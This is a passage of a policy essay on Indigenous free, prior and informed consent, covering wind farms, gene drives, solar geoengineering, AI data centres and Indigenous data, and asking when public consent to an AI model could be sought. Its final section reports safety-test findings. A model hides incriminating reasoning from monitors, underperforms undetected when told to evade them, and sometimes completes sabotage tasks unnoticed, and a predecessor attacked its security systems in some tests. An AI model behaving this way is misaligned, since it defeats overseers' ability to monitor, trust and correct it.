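The size of the payments is consistent with this explanation. Seven million kroner a year from 2024 to 2043 comes to 140 million, or about 87 million in present value at a discount rate of 5%. That is roughly twice what the Court of Appeal had awarded each group, so winning in the Supreme Court improved the herders' position. But the payments to both groups together amount to only about 5% of what the wind farms cost to build, and the companies kept almost everything they had built. An AI developer might also keep its model for a modest payment if it finished the model while the public was still deciding whether to allow it.

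This also gives the next developer a reason to build quickly. A company that builds before the courts rule can expect to negotiate if it loses, whereas waiting and losing would leave it with no project. To remove that incentive, Norway would have to make removal a real possibility or stop construction while a strong claim is before the courts.

The judgment has at least changed what herders ask for. In a report on another power line by the Norwegian engineering magazine TU, *Statnett betalte 1570 reineiere for å bygge en kraftledning*, a Statnett project manager says that conflict has increased since the Fosen judgment and that herders now enter talks with very different expectations. But the turbines at the Øyfjellet wind farm in northern Norway also kept running after an appeal court found its licence invalid in 2026. The court found that the authorities had not properly studied a reindeer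 migration route. According to the company's lawyer, Pål Martin Abell, who had also represented Fosen Vind in the Supreme Court, it did not find a human rights violation. He stressed that the ruling did not mean anyone had to take the turbines down (TU's *Hålogaland lagmannsrett*).

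## Gene drives and solar geoengineering: consent to technologies that cross borders

At Fosen everyone knew whose pasture the turbines would damage. It would be much harder to list the people affected by a gene that spreads through wild mosquitoes, or by particles that dim the sunlight over a continent. Scientists have worked on both technologies, and opponents have demanded that they first get the consent of the people affected.

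### Decision 14/19

An animal normally passes on only one of its two copies of each gene, so a modification to one copy reaches about half of its offspring. A gene drive is engineered DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to the matching one, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. A small release could therefore change a whole wild population, even if the modification harms the animals that carry it. ETC Group (2018), a campaign organisation that monitors new technologies, uses the word "hijack" for this effect. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that transmit malaria. These mosquitoes cross borders, so the modification could reach a country that never approved it.

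In November 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every state, but not the United States, has joined, adopted decision 14/19. They called on governments to consider releasing organisms with gene drives, even in experiments, only if experts had assessed the risks of the particular case, measures to limit harm were in place, and the agreement of the Indigenous peoples and local communities that the release might affect had been sought or obtained.

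The condition about agreement contains so many qualifications that a government could satisfy it without anyone's consent.

- "Calls upon" makes it a request. Decisions of this kind do not bind states in the way the Convention itself does.
- "Where appropriate" leaves open when agreement is necessary and who judges that.
- Governments can choose between three terms: free, prior and informed consent; prior and informed consent, which drops the word "free"; and "approval and involvement".
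- "Sought or obtained" would cover a government that asked, met a refusal and went ahead.
- "In accordance with national circumstances and legislation" allows a state to apply its own law, which may not recognise any right to refuse.

The decision is broader than the UN Declaration in other ways. It covers local communities, whether or not they are Indigenous, and its wording does not limit "potentially affected" to people in the country that makes the release. Its reason for seeking consent is also unusual. The parties noted their expert group's conclusion that consent "might be warranted" because so much about gene drives is uncertain, yet the consent standard requires people to have good information before they agree.

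Each side has read the decision in its own favour. Campaigners did not get the moratorium they wanted, but according to Intellectual Property Watch (2018) they hailed the decision as a landmark. GMWatch, a site that opposes genetic engineering, said that governments "must seek the approval" of the communities concerned. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research (2024), which supports the technology, calls the decision "cautious but supportive" and uses it to argue against further assessments under the Convention. Neither description is accurate. The decision makes a request, which is weaker than "must", and it gives governments little encouragement, since they may consider a release only under three conditions. Its final qualification lets each state choose its own reading.

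### Target Malaria

The research consortium most likely to need consent to a gene drive is Target Malaria, which Imperial College London leads and the Gates Foundation funds. It started in 2012, and a health research institute in Burkina Faso was an early partner. The consortium is working towards gene drives in steps, starting with modified mosquitoes that don't have them. In 2019 it released sterile modified males in Burkina Faso. In August 2025 it released "male bias" mosquitoes, which can breed and produce mostly male young (only female mosquitoes bite). The consent clause in decision 14/19 did not strictly apply to either release, because it covers only organisms with gene drives.

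Target Malaria (2025) reports that before the 2025 release, Burkina Faso's biosafety and environmental assessment agencies responded favourably in July, a health research ethics committee approved the work, and the communities at the field sites agreed to let it proceed in their villages. Agreement had to be collective because a household that refused could not have kept the mosquitoes out. It therefore also covered people who could not decide for themselves, above all small children, who are the main victims of malaria. Whoever speaks for the village decides for all its children, including those whose parents object, whereas in a clinical trial each child's parents would decide.

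That makes the quality of the village's decision very important, but the evidence about it is poor. GMWatch claimed in 2018 that nobody had consulted the villagers or obtained their consent. The African Centre for Biodiversity (2025), which also opposes the project, alleged in an August press release that the project had used intimidation, fear and false promises in seeking consent and had divided communities. The consortium says the villagers agreed. All of these accounts come from parties to the dispute, and there was no independent observer like the district judge who sat through the meetings at Niyamgiri.

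Even if the villagers had agreed freely, their consent would have covered only the mosquitoes they were offered, which carried a modification that dies out. The consent standard would require the project to ask them again before releasing mosquitoes with a modification designed to spread. People far outside the village would then also have a claim to be asked.

The project did not get that far. It released the mosquitoes on 11 August 2025 in Souroukoudingan, a village in western Burkina Faso. According to APA News (2025), the authorities had sealed the project's facilities by 18 August, and the research ministry then announced that all the project's activities in the country had stopped and that the remaining samples would be destroyed. A Burkinabe coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release. But EWN's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign*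 (2025), an AFP report, describes Target Malaria as the latest non-governmental organisation to come under pressure from the country's military rulers, so the government may have acted as much from suspicion of foreign organisations as from concern about the mosquitoes. On 28 August Target Malaria said that its research remained a priority.

A government that overrules a village's consent to a project does not breach the consent standard, which gives peoples a right to refuse projects but not a right to receive them. Still, the state made the final decision here, as it did in Colombia when towns voted no. Burkina Faso's refusal also might not keep the mosquitoes out if a neighbouring country approved a release, which would matter more with a real gene drive.

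### SCoPEx

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spreading particles in the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. According to the Salata Institute's *An Update on SCoPEx*, the Harvard professors David Keith and Frank Keutsch started the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) to measure how such particles behave. A balloon would have carried a gondola with propellers into the stratosphere and released between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of particles, mostly calcium carbonate, according to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*. The researchers would then have compared the plume's spread with their computer simulations. Harvard set up an external advisory committee for SCoPEx in 2019.

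The team planned to test its equipment in June 2021 at Esrange, a launch site near Kiruna in northern Sweden. The site lies in the Sami homeland and belongs to the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation. The corporation's *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* said that the flight would test steering, power, navigation and communication, would release no material, and could not take place unless the advisory committee recommended it.

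Nobody had consulted the Sami about the flight. The Saami Council, which represents Sami organisations in four countries, learned of it in February 2021 from campaigners, including Tom Goldtooth of the Indigenous Environmental Network (Oksanen 2023, *Dimming the midnight sun*). On 24 February the Council and three Swedish environmental organisations wrote to the advisory committee. They objected that the project had arranged the flight without dialogue with the Sami or, as they understood it, with the Swedish government (Saami Council 2021, *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation*). Harvard had appointed the committee itself, and almost all its members were US citizens or residents, with none from Sweden.

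The signatories also refused to treat the flight as a harmless equipment test, because its direct purpose was to make a later release of particles possible. They demanded that nobody advance the technology without "full, global consensus on its acceptability". This goes well beyond the consent standard, which the letter never mentions. Goldtooth invoked that standard at a webinar that June, and the campaign site Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight* states that the project violated the Sami right to free, prior and informed consent.

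At the end of March 2021 the advisory committee recommended "societal engagement" in Sweden before any SCoPEx research there, a step that would probably delay the flight until 2022. The Harvard Crimson reports that the committee planned to listen to Swedish and Indigenous views before making a recommendation on the equipment flights. AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) reports that the Space Corporation cancelled the flight instead, citing divisions among scientists and its talks with experts, stakeholders and Harvard. Some later accounts say that the Swedish government ordered the cancellation, but the difference may be small because the state owns the company.

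The Council then asked Harvard to abandon the project altogether. More than thirty Indigenous organisations signed its June 2021 letter. The Christian Science Monitor's *Solar geoengineering* quotes the letter as withholding approval for the technology over the signatories' lands and skies and "in any ecosystems anywhere". Harvard had not publicly replied by August 2023, when the researchers announced that they intended to suspend the experiment. The university confirmed in March 2024 that the experiment had ended.

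Accounts of why SCoPEx ended differ. Harvey (2024), in *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*, attributes the failure to conduct field tests to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. Keutsch told E&E News in an email, quoted by Scientific American, that it was time to pursue other research and that he had learned important lessons about governance and engagement. The explanations are compatible, since losing a launch site and spending three years in controversy would give a scientist good reason to work on something else. In the *Science* article *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance*, members of the advisory committee concluded that standardised or centralised rules, made in advance, can lessen such tensions. In the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering's *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications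 for Research Governance*, Shuchi Talati, the committee's last co-chair, rejects the claim that SCoPEx showed that governing small early experiments is impossible.

### How far a refusal reaches

The test flight belongs at the bottom of the sliding scale if judged by its physical effects, since a balloon full of instruments would have done far less to Sami land than one turbine at Fosen. On that view, the project owed the Sami notice and a discussion, which it did not provide, but it did not need their consent.

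The Council's case depends on judging the whole programme. The Inter-American Court offers some support for this, because in the Saramaka case it required impact assessments to count proposed projects as well as existing ones. But in 2021 no government was proposing to dim the sun, so the Council was objecting to something the research might eventually lead to. The SCoPEx team had resisted exactly this. According to the Council's letter, the team argued that no single project should have to settle whether deployment would be ethical or who should decide, since other fields of research carry no such burden. (A training run raises a similar question about AI, because it precedes any use of the model.)

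The team's argument is reasonable for one experiment but weaker for a series. If each small test is too minor to need consent, the public might not be asked until the technology is ready and its developers have years of work to protect. Oksanen observes that Indigenous peoples have learned that they can often stop a project only at an early stage, before anyone can cite sunk costs.

Goldtooth's use of the standard is hard to reconcile with the position of Geoengineering Monitor, another part of the campaign, that the risks are ones "that community consultation and engagement cannot resolve". On that view, Sami consent would not have made the flight acceptable. The Council's objection was similarly broad. Åsa Larsson Blind, its vice president, said that the Council had reacted "instinctively", because the idea contradicts its view that people should adapt to nature. The standard allows a people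 to refuse for that reason, without showing that the balloon would do any damage.

Other Indigenous groups have answered differently. Oksanen describes a cloud-brightening experiment at the Great Barrier Reef that went ahead with the consent of the Manduburra, the traditional owners, and with an Indigenous observer taking part. In Haida Gwaii, off western Canada, one of the two Haida band councils approved an ocean fertilisation experiment but the other did not, and many Haida thought it was carried out in bad faith. The Manduburra could consent to an experiment in their own waters, but nobody would read this as permission to brighten clouds everywhere. By the same logic, a Sami refusal settles only what happens over Sami land.

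The philosopher Mathias Risse takes roughly that position in *On the Role of Solar Geoengineering in Combatting Climate Change* (2023). He argues that Harvard should write back to the Council, respectfully disagree, and find another location for SCoPEx. He supports the research because the world may one day need the technology, but he also thinks decision-makers should take Indigenous views especially seriously. People not yet born cannot take part in decisions about the climate, and he argues that the best substitute is to hear the widest range of human experience with nature, including traditions that differ sharply from the culture that caused the crisis.

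Risse works at Harvard and thanks Keith for introducing him to the controversy, though he argues openly and gives the Council's case a fair hearing. The problem with finding another location is that a project that moves each time a people objects may end up over whoever is least able to object. Goldtooth says that SCoPEx had earlier considered a site near Tucson, Arizona, and that the Yaqui, who live nearby, were "appalled" when he told them. Risse's argument also gives Indigenous peoples an influential voice but no power to refuse the technology itself. A power to refuse would need a different justification, because the Sami would have to claim it as people who share the atmosphere with everyone else.

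### Whether everyone downwind has to agree

One possible justification for seeking consent is the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The Oxford Principles, a set of proposals for governing geoengineering, rely on it when they recommend that researchers notify and consult the people affected by their work and "ideally" obtain their prior informed consent. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, the philosopher Wong asks what consent could mean when those people include the whole world, and compares three kinds of consent.

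- **Explicit consent** means that people actually agree to the decision. Wong considers it practically impossible to ask everyone who would be affected, and literally impossible to ask future generations. Nobody can opt out of a changed sky, so it is hard to see how consent could be voluntary. Scientists themselves do not know enough for it to be properly informed.
- **Implied consent** means inferring agreement from how people behave in a similar situation, for example by showing that they already accept a technology with a comparable risk. This needs an objective way to compare risks, which is doubtful when nobody knows the probabilities. It also assumes that people's values stay the same from one setting to another. In practice, experts would end up deciding what everyone else had agreed to.
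- **Hypothetical consent** means asking what reasonable people would accept under fair conditions. It is the easiest to apply because nobody has to be asked, and for the same reason it is unclear why it should bind anyone. People also disagree deeply about what a good life is, and so about which conditions are fair.

Wong leaves the choice between them open, arguing that it depends on a prior view of politics. People who want citizens to take part directly in decisions will naturally ask for explicit consent, while those who trust elected representatives may be satisfied if citizens would accept the institutions that decide. He concludes that nobody should assume explicit consent is the right kind. He says one can either defend a political ideal and derive a form of consent from it, or start with the particular technology and the beliefs of the people it affects.

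Phil Macnaghten and Bronislaw Szerszynski argue that putting particles into the stratosphere is inherently undemocratic, because people could neither opt out nor control it once it had begun. Wong replies that this does not follow, since people can consent without deciding directly. He is right about the logic, but his own account makes implied and hypothetical consent look like poor substitutes for a direct decision, so the objection is still troubling for anyone who wants to go ahead with geoengineering.

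In 2009, David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer wanted informed consent to be a rule for geoengineering research. By 2013 they had concluded that the medical idea of consent did not fit, and proposed that institutions could make legitimate decisions if they were themselves legitimate, represented everyone affected and respected people's moral rights. This avoids asking billions of individuals for consent. But no such institution exists for the atmosphere, and a country's government may not represent its own people well. For example, Burkina Faso's military rulers stopped Target Malaria on the country's behalf, regardless of what the villagers wanted.

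The philosopher Kyle Whyte, a member of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation, thinks that the urgency of the climate crisis does not remove the need for Indigenous consent. Before any early research that could exert a large degree of control over Indigenous peoples' basic needs and ways of life, he wants a process built together with them and in keeping with their customary laws. In a passage that Risse quotes, Whyte calls such obligations "simply part of what has to be done", not "roadblocks", because scientists and engineers have harmed these peoples before.

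Whyte's proposal shows a gap in Wong's comparison. The objection that nobody can ask every individual does not apply to the consent standard, which requires the agreement of peoples through their own institutions. Wong mentions consent by groups only in passing, as a controversial idea that needs more work. Asking several thousand peoples would be a huge task, but it is possible in a way that asking everybody alive is not. (This is an inference from Wong's argument. He does not discuss the UN Declaration.)

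Seeking consent from peoples instead of individuals would still leave two of Wong's difficulties. Consent must be ongoing, but withdrawing it could be dangerous with solar geoengineering, since suddenly stopping the release of particles might let the suppressed warming return quickly. The Council's letter calls this risk "termination shock". It may also be impossible to recall a gene drive. The first generation to agree would therefore bind its descendants far more tightly than a community does by leasing land to a mine for twenty years.

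If a technology needs full global consensus, one refusal is enough to keep things as they are, and the people who suffer most from the present situation never consented to that either. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, most of them young children in Africa. Warming harms the Sami themselves, because midwinter thaws cover the pastures with ice and force herders to buy expensive fodder. Defenders of a strict rule can reply that releasing something irreversible is a graver step than declining to, and that cutting emissions is a known remedy for the main cause of warming. This reply is strong against solar geoengineering but weaker against gene drives, because malaria has persisted despite bed nets and drugs, and a village that wants the mosquitoes gone would have to wait for the agreement of people who may never catch the disease.

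## Data centres and Indigenous data: where the standard already reaches AI

Gene drives and solar geoengineering are still mostly experiments, but the AI industry already affects Indigenous peoples through its training data and the data centres where companies train and run AI models. Indigenous peoples in Brazil, Canada and the United States are contesting large data centres, saying that nobody properly consulted them or assessed the harm. Each site lies outside the land that the authorities treat as the people's own, which makes it harder for them to claim a right to refuse.

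### The Anacé and TikTok's data centre

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is having its first Latin American data centre built in the Pecém port complex in the Brazilian state of Ceará. Exame's *ByteDance, dona do TikTok, estuda ampliar operação de data centers no Brasil* (2026) puts the cost of the current phase at $10 billion and its electricity demand at about 300 megawatts. The government approved the project to serve only foreign markets.

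The Anacé, an Indigenous people who live nearby, filed a formal complaint in late August 2025 demanding that the state suspend the permit process, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2025). They worry about water because the site is two kilometres from the Cauípe Lagoon and the Cauípe River runs through their whole territory.

The state environmental agency, Semace, used a simplified licensing procedure, and the developer, Omnia, began building in January 2026. Lemos reports in *Licenciamento do data center do TikTok não considerou geradores a diesel* that experts for the federal prosecutors thought the simplified procedure was wrong for a project with 120 diesel generators. Omnia replied that the generators were only for emergencies.

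In May, federal prosecutors and public defenders recommended that the Anacé be consulted before the data centre opened. According to Diário do Nordeste's *MPF e DPU recomendam adequações ambientais para início de atividades*, Semace answered that the project did not affect Anacé land, and that the communities directly affected by a hydrogen hub planned for the same area had already spoken at a public hearing. But speaking at a hearing about a hydrogen hub does not amount to consent to a data centre. Omnia made a stronger factual argument, that its cooling system would use less than 30 cubic metres of water a day. If that is right, the threat to the river is small, though the prosecutors complained of conflicting estimates.

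The prosecutors and defenders sued in September. According to TNOnline's *MPF e DPU pedem paralisação de mega data center do TikTok*, they want Semace to withhold the operating licence until the Anacé have been consulted and a full environmental impact study has been completed. If they win, the Anacé will get the consultation that Brazil owes them under Convention 169, but not a right to refuse the data centre.

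The suit also targets the data centre's opening, not its construction. *Entidades pedem paralisação imediata das obras do data center do TikTok* (Fischer, 2026) reports that four civil society organisations asked for an immediate halt to the works. Without a halt, the Anacé could win everything the prosecutors want and still end up discussing a finished project, much as the Fosen herders did.

In November 2026 construction was continuing, Omnia planned to open the data centre in the third quarter of 2027, and ByteDance was already looking for a company to develop a second phase. A mission from Brazil's national and state human rights councils had recommended reviewing the licences and consulting the affected communities. US export rules may delay the project more than either measure would. Under rules published on 19 November, exporters need a licence to send certain advanced chips to Brazil,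 and Veja's *Exceção dos EUA não garante chips para data center do TikTok* describes this as a new uncertainty for the timetable.

### Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation and Wonder Valley

Wonder Valley is a plan by the television investor Kevin O'Leary to build a C$70 billion park of AI data centres in northern Alberta. It would have its own gas-fired power supply and up to 7.5 gigawatts of capacity. The site is about 130 kilometres from the reserve of Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation but within the Nation's traditional territory, where members have traplines and treaty rights.

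Chief Sheldon Sunshine says he learned of the project from a press release in December 2024. Appel's *First Nation says it wasn't consulted on celebrity businessman's proposed data centre* reports that Alberta's technology minister, Nate Glubish, wrote three days after the release that his ministry had been helping O'Leary's team with regulation for several months. The company says it has consulted in good faith "from the outset", which is consistent with Sunshine's account only if "the outset" means some time after the announcement.

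The Nation has brought three court challenges against the province's decisions:

- In April 2025 it challenged a licence that lets the local municipality take six million cubic metres of water from the Smoky River, on the ground that Alberta had not consulted it at all.
- In September 2026 it challenged the decision to exempt Wonder Valley from an environmental impact assessment.
- In October 2026 it challenged the consultation itself, in which it had 15 working days to respond to the project plans.

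O'Leary's company tried to have the water case thrown out. *Canadian tribe claims victory in first battle* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) reports that Justice P.K. Johal refused in August 2026 because the company's link to the municipality's licence was "contingent and speculative". Sunshine accuses the province of using the municipality to avoid its duties to the Nation. The ruling helps him for now, but Alberta may argue that if the link is so speculative, harm from the data centre is irrelevant to a case about the licence.

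Glubish defends the exemption by arguing that environmental impact assessments are for projects with uncertain effects, whereas data centres and gas power are known technology. According to Head Topics' *Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation Sues Alberta Over Wonder Valley Data Centre*, developers must still get approval from the utilities regulator and meet limits on emissions, noise and water. His argument would be persuasive for an ordinary data centre but is much weaker for one that would need more than five times as much electricity as the city of Edmonton.

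The exemption also weakens the Nation's position on Canada's sliding scale. The Nation needs evidence of serious harm to claim deep consultation, and the province has declined to order the study that would best provide it. The Nation commissioned its own study from Robert Davies, a physicist at Utah State University. MeteoWeb's *Il mega data center Wonder Valley* (2026) reports his estimates that the project would use 18 gigawatts of energy and emit 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than 4% of Canada's emissions. His 18 gigawatts may be compatible with the company's 7.5 if he counted all the energy in the gas, since power stations turn only about half of it into electricity, but this is an inference from the two figures. An official assessment could have settled whether they are compatible.

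The water case is due to be heard in December 2026. The Nation has also asked for a federal assessment, and the company says it will cooperate if Ottawa requires one. In June, Global News' *Alberta First Nation in court over massive proposed 'Wonder Valley'* described the project as still a concept, so there was still time to seek consent before the project went ahead.

### The Tonawanda Seneca Nation and STAMP

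The Science, Technology and Advanced Manufacturing Park (STAMP) is a 1,250-acre industrial site in western New York. It borders the Big Woods, a forest where members of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation hunt and gather food and medicinal plants. The Nation, which has about 1,200 members, has opposed the park from the beginning.

In 2025 the Genesee County Economic Development Center, the agency that runs the park, chose the developer Stream to build a 250-megawatt data centre there. The Nation and the Sierra Club sued in July, alleging that the agency had approved about $472 million in subsidies after reviewing general concepts instead of concrete plans, according to Native News Online's *Tonawanda Seneca Nation and Sierra Club File Litigation Challenging Environmental Review Process*. Their claim relied on New York's environmental review law, which protects every resident and gives the Nation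 no power to refuse the project.

The agency dropped the plan, then considered a new one from Stream with twice the power demand. Investigative Post's *Genesee IDA has 'conflict of interest' in data center* (2026) reports that the agency would lead the environmental review again and could earn $76 million to $126 million in fees if its own board approved the project. The Nation asked the state's environment department to take over, but the department declined in January 2026. The agency's spokesman said that anyone leading the review would benefit, including the state. That is a good reason to choose a reviewer who wouldn't benefit, as India's Supreme Court did when it sent a judge to observe the Niyamgiri votes.

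The Nation also lacked basic information. Mark Masse, the agency's head, told a local television station that a disclosure agreement prevented him from naming the company that would use the data centre (WKBW's *'Not being transparent': Residents oppose proposed data center in Genesee County*). Without the name, nobody could look up how the company had treated its neighbours elsewhere. Masse argued for the project by saying that the county, the town and the school district would receive $285 million over 30 years.

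In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for large new data centres for one year. The STAMP project was still on hold in late October, according to WXXI News' *Edwards Vacuum opens $319 million plant at Genesee County's STAMP* (2026). *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers* (Ashley, 2026) reports that Stream's $142 million purchase of land at the park was still to go ahead, with a final deadline in March.

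A people that governs the site is in a much stronger position. The Seminole Nation in Oklahoma passed a moratorium on data centres in March 2026. The Tonawanda Seneca cannot do the same for a site half a mile outside their reservation, although the noise may drive away the animals they hunt. Under the UN Declaration, the test is whether a project affects a people's lands, wherever the project stands, but none of the three disputes has yet produced a ruling on that basis.

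### Who controls a language

Indigenous peoples also claim authority over data about themselves. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a response to gaps in global data standards.

- **Collective benefit** means that Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
- **Authority to control** means that they should govern how others collect and use it.
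- **Responsibility** means that anyone who works with the data should be able to show how this supports the people's self-determination.
- **Ethics** means that the people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage.

Authority to control is the principle closest to the consent standard, because it gives the decision to the people rather than to whoever holds the data. But the principles do not bind companies, so in practice a people's control depends on contracts or on holding the data themselves.

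The Wiikwemkoong First Nation in Ontario has chosen to store its own data. AP's *A First Nation community in Canada is using a data center* describes a server room the size of a single-car garage that holds video recordings of people speaking the Anishinaabe language, along with health data and administrative documents. The community had been storing its information in a Microsoft data centre in Toronto. Chief Tim Ominika wants to prevent anyone else from "having authority" over what happens to it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, relies on a licence that governs the use of its language recordings and has rejected corporate offers to buy them.

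Neither method covers material that is already public. Azin and colleagues, working with Inuit partners, collected 417 openly available documents on the Canadian Arctic, about 31,000 pages, to study how academic literature represents Indigenous knowledge. An AI developer could collect the same pages without speaking to any Inuit. Outsiders also produced much of the online material about Indigenous peoples, and they may hold the copyright.

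### Why later consent comes too late

Withdrawing a text is very difficult once a developer has trained a model on it. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, so that the model predicts the next word better. A dictionary of an Indigenous language may change many of these numbers by tiny amounts, and other texts change the same numbers. No separate part of the model corresponds to the dictionary, so engineers cannot simply cut it out.

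The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which forbids unauthorised data mining, once demanded that AI repositories delete data improperly extracted from it. Deleting a dictionary from a training collection keeps it out of later models trained on that collection, but doesn't change models that have already learned from it. A developer could retrain an existing model without the dictionary, which is expensive, or try to suppress what the model learned, which is hard to verify. The developer cannot recall copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

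A people can still negotiate payment, credit or limits on future use. Such an agreement is a settlement after the fact, as at Fosen, and does not make the original use consensual. Article 11 of the Declaration, on redress for cultural and intellectual property taken without consent, fits this situation better than the articles on prior consent.

### Whether a right for everyone weakens the Indigenous right

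The United Nations' theme for its International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples in August 2025 was "Indigenous Peoples and AI: Defending Rights, Shaping Futures". A theme creates no duties, but this one presents AI as a matter of particular peoples' rights. Indigenous peoples have reason to be wary of the demand for public buy-in, which presents AI as a concern of the public as a whole instead.

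Azin and colleagues insist that Indigenous communities are rights holders with decision-making authority, not merely stakeholders or interest groups. If everybody has to consent, governments may come to see an Indigenous people as one interest group among many, and a small one. (Applying this concern to superintelligence is an inference, since Azin and colleagues write about research and data.)

*Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily the distinction between consent and participation can be lost. The paper supports giving the people affected by AI a say in its design. Its precedents for participation from other fields include Indigenous consent to the use of traditional knowledge, trade union bargaining and Japanese town planning. All of these involve people in decisions, but a resident at a planning workshop usually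 cannot stop the plan.

New York's moratorium protects the Tonawanda Seneca along with everyone else, but Truthout's *As Data Centers Sidestep Tribal Consultations, Tribal Nations Are Fighting Back* argues that it does not address Native nations' lack of any right to be consulted. When the one-year moratorium ends, the Nation could lose that protection and still have no right to be consulted, and officials could cite a public process as if it had answered the Nation's claim.

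The World Bank's history gives the concern some support. The Bank rejected Emil Salim's proposal to require consent from all affected communities, but the IFC later accepted a consent requirement for Indigenous peoples alone. This narrower right may have been easier to win because it covered fewer communities, though the Bank's objections to a veto suggest it might have rejected Salim's proposal anyway.

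An Indigenous people's claim rests on its self-determination, its bond with a territory and a history of dispossession, while a general public's claim rests on its exposure to the risk and its democratic authority over its government. Recognising the public's claim therefore doesn't remove any of the reasons for the Indigenous one.

India already requires both community and family consent in one statute, the 2013 land law that the Sundargarh villages used against the cement mine. The law requires the gram sabha's consent in protected tribal areas and, Jauhar and colleagues note, the consent of 80% of affected families when the state acquires land for private companies for public purposes. The family rule has not replaced the gram sabha's collective decision with a count of households, because the law names a separate body for each decision.

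The ballot in Sipacapa blurred the two claims. A public vote on AI would be less likely to do so if the law stated in advance that the result could not count as any Indigenous people's consent.

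## When consent to an AI system would have to be asked

Under the consent standard, a public vote on AI would also have to take place before any decision that allows the proposal to proceed. For a mine, the concession, the permit or the first day of digging can serve as the deadline. It is harder for outsiders to tell when an AI system begins, because a company commits money to computers before it has designed the model and uses the model for its own work before it sells access.

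### Five points at which somebody could ask

1. A company funds and builds its computing capacity. It has committed itself to sites, chips and debts, but nobody can yet describe the model. By November 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to about 30 gigawatts of capacity, while reportedly making about $13 billion a year.
2. The company starts a training run. By then it has the chips, a design and much of the data. The new model does not exist yet, so a refusal can still prevent it.
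3. The company begins internal use. The model exists and thieves could copy it. The company can delete it, but cannot take back what the model has already contributed to its software and research.
4. The company releases the model as an online service. It can withdraw access later, but it cannot undo what customers have done in the meantime.
5. The company publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone can then keep a copy, so a later refusal achieves nothing.

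Which of these points is early enough depends on what counts as the proposal. If it is a particular model, the last moment for prior consent is just before the training run. If it is the company's whole programme, the public should have its say before the data centres are built, because expensive equipment creates pressure to use it, as Vedanta's refinery below the Niyamgiri hills did. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 chips online for whatever follows OpenAI's latest model. Those chips could also run existing models, so public consent to the data centres would not amount to consent to a superintelligence.

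On either reading, release is too late to ask for consent, although people often learn what a model can do only at that point. Models have also affected outside systems during pre-release testing, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Path to Astra* (2026).

### GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the model might come to mark the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI is a lower threshold than superintelligence, but the weeks before the release show how little time the public would have had to decide whether to consent.

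OpenAI rates its models under its own Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, which is above High, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

Most of the dates below come from *Path to Astra* and three other OpenAI documents: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release. The account of the demonstration in Washington comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly building Astra*.

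| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the public could know |
|---|---|---|
| No published date | Started training Astra | The company's spending and its aim of building AGI |
| Around 1 August | Demonstrated Astra to politicians and regulators in Washington | Press reports that a new model was in testing |
| 6 August | Reached the cut-off date for Astra's training data, and concluded that night that it could not rule out the Critical level | Nothing new until the next day |
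| 7 August | Announced that conclusion and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | That the model might be Critical, according to preliminary tests |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra | Nothing until OpenAI disclosed it on 1 September |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Results of tests on hacking, refusals and respect for security limits |
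| 3 September | Released Astra to a limited set of organisations and published the system card | That Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor |
| 9 September | Revised the system card | That a lack of observed failures in tests does not establish reliability |

Nobody outside OpenAI could have timed a request for prior consent, because the company's summary of the training data gives no starting date. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman declined to discuss the model's internal details but said its training run was OpenAI's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation.

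A public that voted just after 7 August would have known about the possible Critical rating. But voters would in effect have been choosing how long to wait, because the model already existed and OpenAI had said it would eventually release it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

Better information came out on 1 September, which would have given voters two days to study it. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

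OpenAI published the least welcome findings about Astra when it released the model. Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI had said two days earlier that it would publish fuller results at launch. That may be normal for a product, but consent requires people to have such information before the decision.

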